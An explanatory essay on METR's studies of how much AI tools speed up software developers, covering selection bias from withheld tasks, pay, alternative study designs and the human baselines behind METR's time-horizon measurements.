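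Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, and the tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. These results are now out of date, since most of the AI help came from Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Becker and colleagues already suspected that heavy AI users might avoid such a study. Nobody had raised this during recruitment, but one participant later said they would probably not take part again because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

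### The second study

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before, and more than 800 tasks.

| | First study | Second study, returning | Second study, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
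| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero. METR judged the data unreliable mainly because more developers were declining to take part and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

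METR also found problems with the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others struggled to report how long a task had taken because they did something else while AI agents worked in the background. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

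### What withholding does to the average

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. AI would cut the time for 30 of them by 50% and for the other 70 by 10%. The average saving is

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%

If she withholds the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the study finds a 10% saving. The coin flip still works, so 10% is correct for the tasks she submits, but it is less than half the saving across all her work. Neither weighting nor recruiting more developers like her would correct this, because the study would still have no results for the kind of task she withholds.

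The bias is smaller if only some developers withhold tasks, and METR's survey found that 30% to 50% of developers do. If half the developers withhold the 30 tasks and the other half submit everything, the measured saving is about 17%. However, the tasks people dread doing by hand are probably long. If the withheld tasks take four hours without AI and the others take two, the true saving in total working time is 28%, so the shortfall is larger than the simple average suggests.

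Unfinished tasks cause a separate bias because they drop out of the data after random assignment. Suppose half of all tasks take one hour without AI and half take five, and AI saves 20% on both. The average should be 3 hours without AI and 2.4 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to 2.3 hours, and AI appears to slow them down slightly. Adjusting for developers' time forecasts corrects much of this bias, but not the part caused by tasks that turn out harder than expected. The first study had little of this problem. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and they said they deliberately dropped 24 others for reasons unrelated to AI.

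In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the outside blogger TFD tried to estimate how much of the time saving the second study missed. TFD found an overall saving of 6% in the published data, with 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing developers resembled the one who had gained most, at 25%, and arrived at a saving of about 20%.

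TFD presents this as a rough exercise that deliberately favours large effects. But it isn't an upper limit, because it assumes that the missing tasks resemble the best submitted ones. If AI shortens a job from 20 hours to two, it saves 90% of the time, which is far outside that range.

### Pay, expectations and returning developers

The cut in pay from $150 to $50 may also have discouraged people from taking part. Its effect can't be measured within the second study, because everyone in it received the lower rate. Comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect either, because AI tools improved and developers came to expect more from them over the same months.

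METR believes, based on its interviews and surveys, that expectations mattered more than pay. The participant who wanted no repeat of the first study had earned $150 an hour and still disliked the terms, which is a small piece of evidence for this view.

The effect of pay also depends on how much time a developer expects AI to save. Suppose a task takes two hours with AI and ten without, and the developer values her time at $100 an hour. Without AI she works eight extra hours, which she values at $800. If the study pays $50 an hour, she receives $400 for them and is $400 worse off. If it pays $150, she receives $1,200 and is $400 better off. If AI would save her only one hour, the $50 rate leaves her just $50 worse off. Low pay therefore shrinks the sample, and it discourages people most from submitting the tasks where they expect AI to help most.

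Reusing participants also makes the results harder to compare. AI slowed the original group of 16 developers by 19%, while the ten who returned later saved 18% of their time with it. The difference may not be due only to better AI, because the later result covers only those who came back, and they had more practice by then. METR had trained participants in the AI code editor Cursor during the first study, and 69% of developers kept using it afterwards, so some of their later skill may come from the earlier experiment.

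The newcomers aren't a clean comparison group either, because METR recruited them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By a rough calculation, the gap between the two groups in the second study is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The data therefore show that developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to include, and their own accounts indicate which way this probably biased the result. Neither source shows how much of this selection came from pay, expectations or having taken part before. To separate the effects of pay and expectations, METR could offer randomly chosen developers $50 or $150, vary the share of work without AI, and count who accepts. To measure the effect of reusing developers, it would also need newcomers from the same kinds of project as the returning developers.

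### The proposed remedies

METR listed six other ways to study the question, and each gives something up:

| Proposal | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Costs more per hour and leaves out long projects |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Less like developers' real work |
| AI for all of a developer's tasks or for none | More people may refuse, and the result is less precise |
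| Questionnaires | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Heavy users differ from light users in other ways |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | Do not measure how people work with AI |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes dropping the control group. Engineers would do about 50 tasks with the latest AI, and researchers would estimate how long the same tasks would take without it. The post puts the cost at around $10,000 per new model. This is cheap and nobody has to give up AI, but the researchers would be guessing how long the tasks take without AI.

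Since February 2026, METR has mostly chosen methods that do not require developers to work without AI. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling, but no new developer trial.

The survey, published in May (METR 2026), asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Selection is also a problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. About 70% of participants were paid, receiving $200 on average.

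METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first study had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

A gain in speed differs from a gain in value because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten is ten times as fast, but she might never have built it by hand. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses a simple economic model to show that the gain in value lies between the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI and the speed-up on those they choose with it. A developer who withholds her new AI-friendly tasks from a trial therefore moves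 the result towards the first, lower figure. The result is still biased, but the tasks she submits may be closer to the work she would do without AI.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model estimate the salaries. If the figure is accurate and refers to that month's salary, a developer earning $150,000 a year would want about $3,600 to go without AI for a month. METR warns that trials that ask developers to work without AI may keep getting more expensive as the extra effort of doing so grows.

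In November, METR published work using two other approaches. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. The assessment didn't require anyone to work without AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

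The other approach is to return to random assignment. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training script run faster. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

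This design is a clever way around refusal, because both groups have AI and nobody can withhold a task. Some people may still object to using the older model, but probably far fewer than object to using none. The design can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a pilot with one task provides little evidence about other kinds of work. The design is most useful to an AI developer deciding whether a new model speeds up research more than the previous one.

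### Timing people for METR's task measurements

METR's tests of AI agents also depend on people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by how long tasks take humans. A model has a 50% time horizon of five hours if it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. METR therefore needed human times for all 170 tasks in the original version.

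METR recruited skilled people from outside the organisation for most of the longer tasks, and its own staff did the shortest ones. These "baseliners" needed to know the field but not the particular task. METR excluded failed attempts and cheating from the task times, and estimated the times for some tasks itself. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, baseliners worked under close observation, mostly had to stop after eight hours, and had an incentive to drop tasks they were making no progress on.

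Researchers can't time the same person twice on a task, because she is no longer new to it. If she needs eight hours at first and three on a second try, the average is 5.5 hours, which makes any model that can do the task look less capable than it should. Even a failed attempt teaches her which approaches don't work. Every extra measurement therefore needs another qualified person, and for a 40-hour task each one takes a full working week.

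Baseliners are also much slower than people who know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to resolve the same issues. If that ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a baseliner 12 hours might take a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The developers in METR's first experiment had worked on their projects for an average of five years, so they had far less to gain from AI than a newcomer would.

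Excluding failed attempts biases the times. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in three and five hours, and two give up but would have needed 12 hours each. The successes average four hours, but all four people would have averaged eight. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

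That is reassuring about the trend, except that ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the trend could be wrong.

The measurement is weakest for long tasks, because METR more often has to guess how long a human would take. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives this as one reason the estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

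Tasks look shorter than they are when baseliners give up on them, and developers who withhold tasks make AI look less useful than it is. Both choices lead safety tests to underestimate AI, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### The right to refuse the control condition

Participants' right to stop at any time includes the right to decline tasks they would have to do without AI, even after they have signed up. In the first study, developers committed to finishing every task they submitted. It is reasonable to ask for that commitment, but researchers who respect the right to stop can't guarantee that nobody will use it selectively.

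Higher pay would reduce refusals and raise few ethical problems, since undue influence is a minor concern when the main risk is a few hours of tedious work. Withholding all pay until a developer had finished her no-AI tasks would be worse, because if she stopped early she would lose everything she had earned, not just a bonus. A company could instead order its own programmers to work without AI, but it is not obvious that an employee can freely consent to her manager's experiment.

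METR could also ask developers to do less work without AI, since many objected to doing half of their work that way. If random assignment ruled out AI for only one task in five, METR would need about 56% more tasks to get an equally precise result, or roughly 1,250 instead of 800. It could also let developers stop a no-AI task after four hours and record only that it would have taken longer. A developer facing a 20-hour task would then have much less reason to keep it off the list.

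The remaining refusals are useful data if METR records them. Developers could list all their planned work and mark the tasks they would not do without AI, and METR would randomise only the others. Suppose they mark 30% of tasks, and METR measures a 10% time saving on the rest. If AI saves between 10% and 90% on the marked tasks, the average saving across all tasks is between 10% and 34%. This range is wide, but it reflects what developers were willing to do, and none of them has to work without AI on a task they marked.
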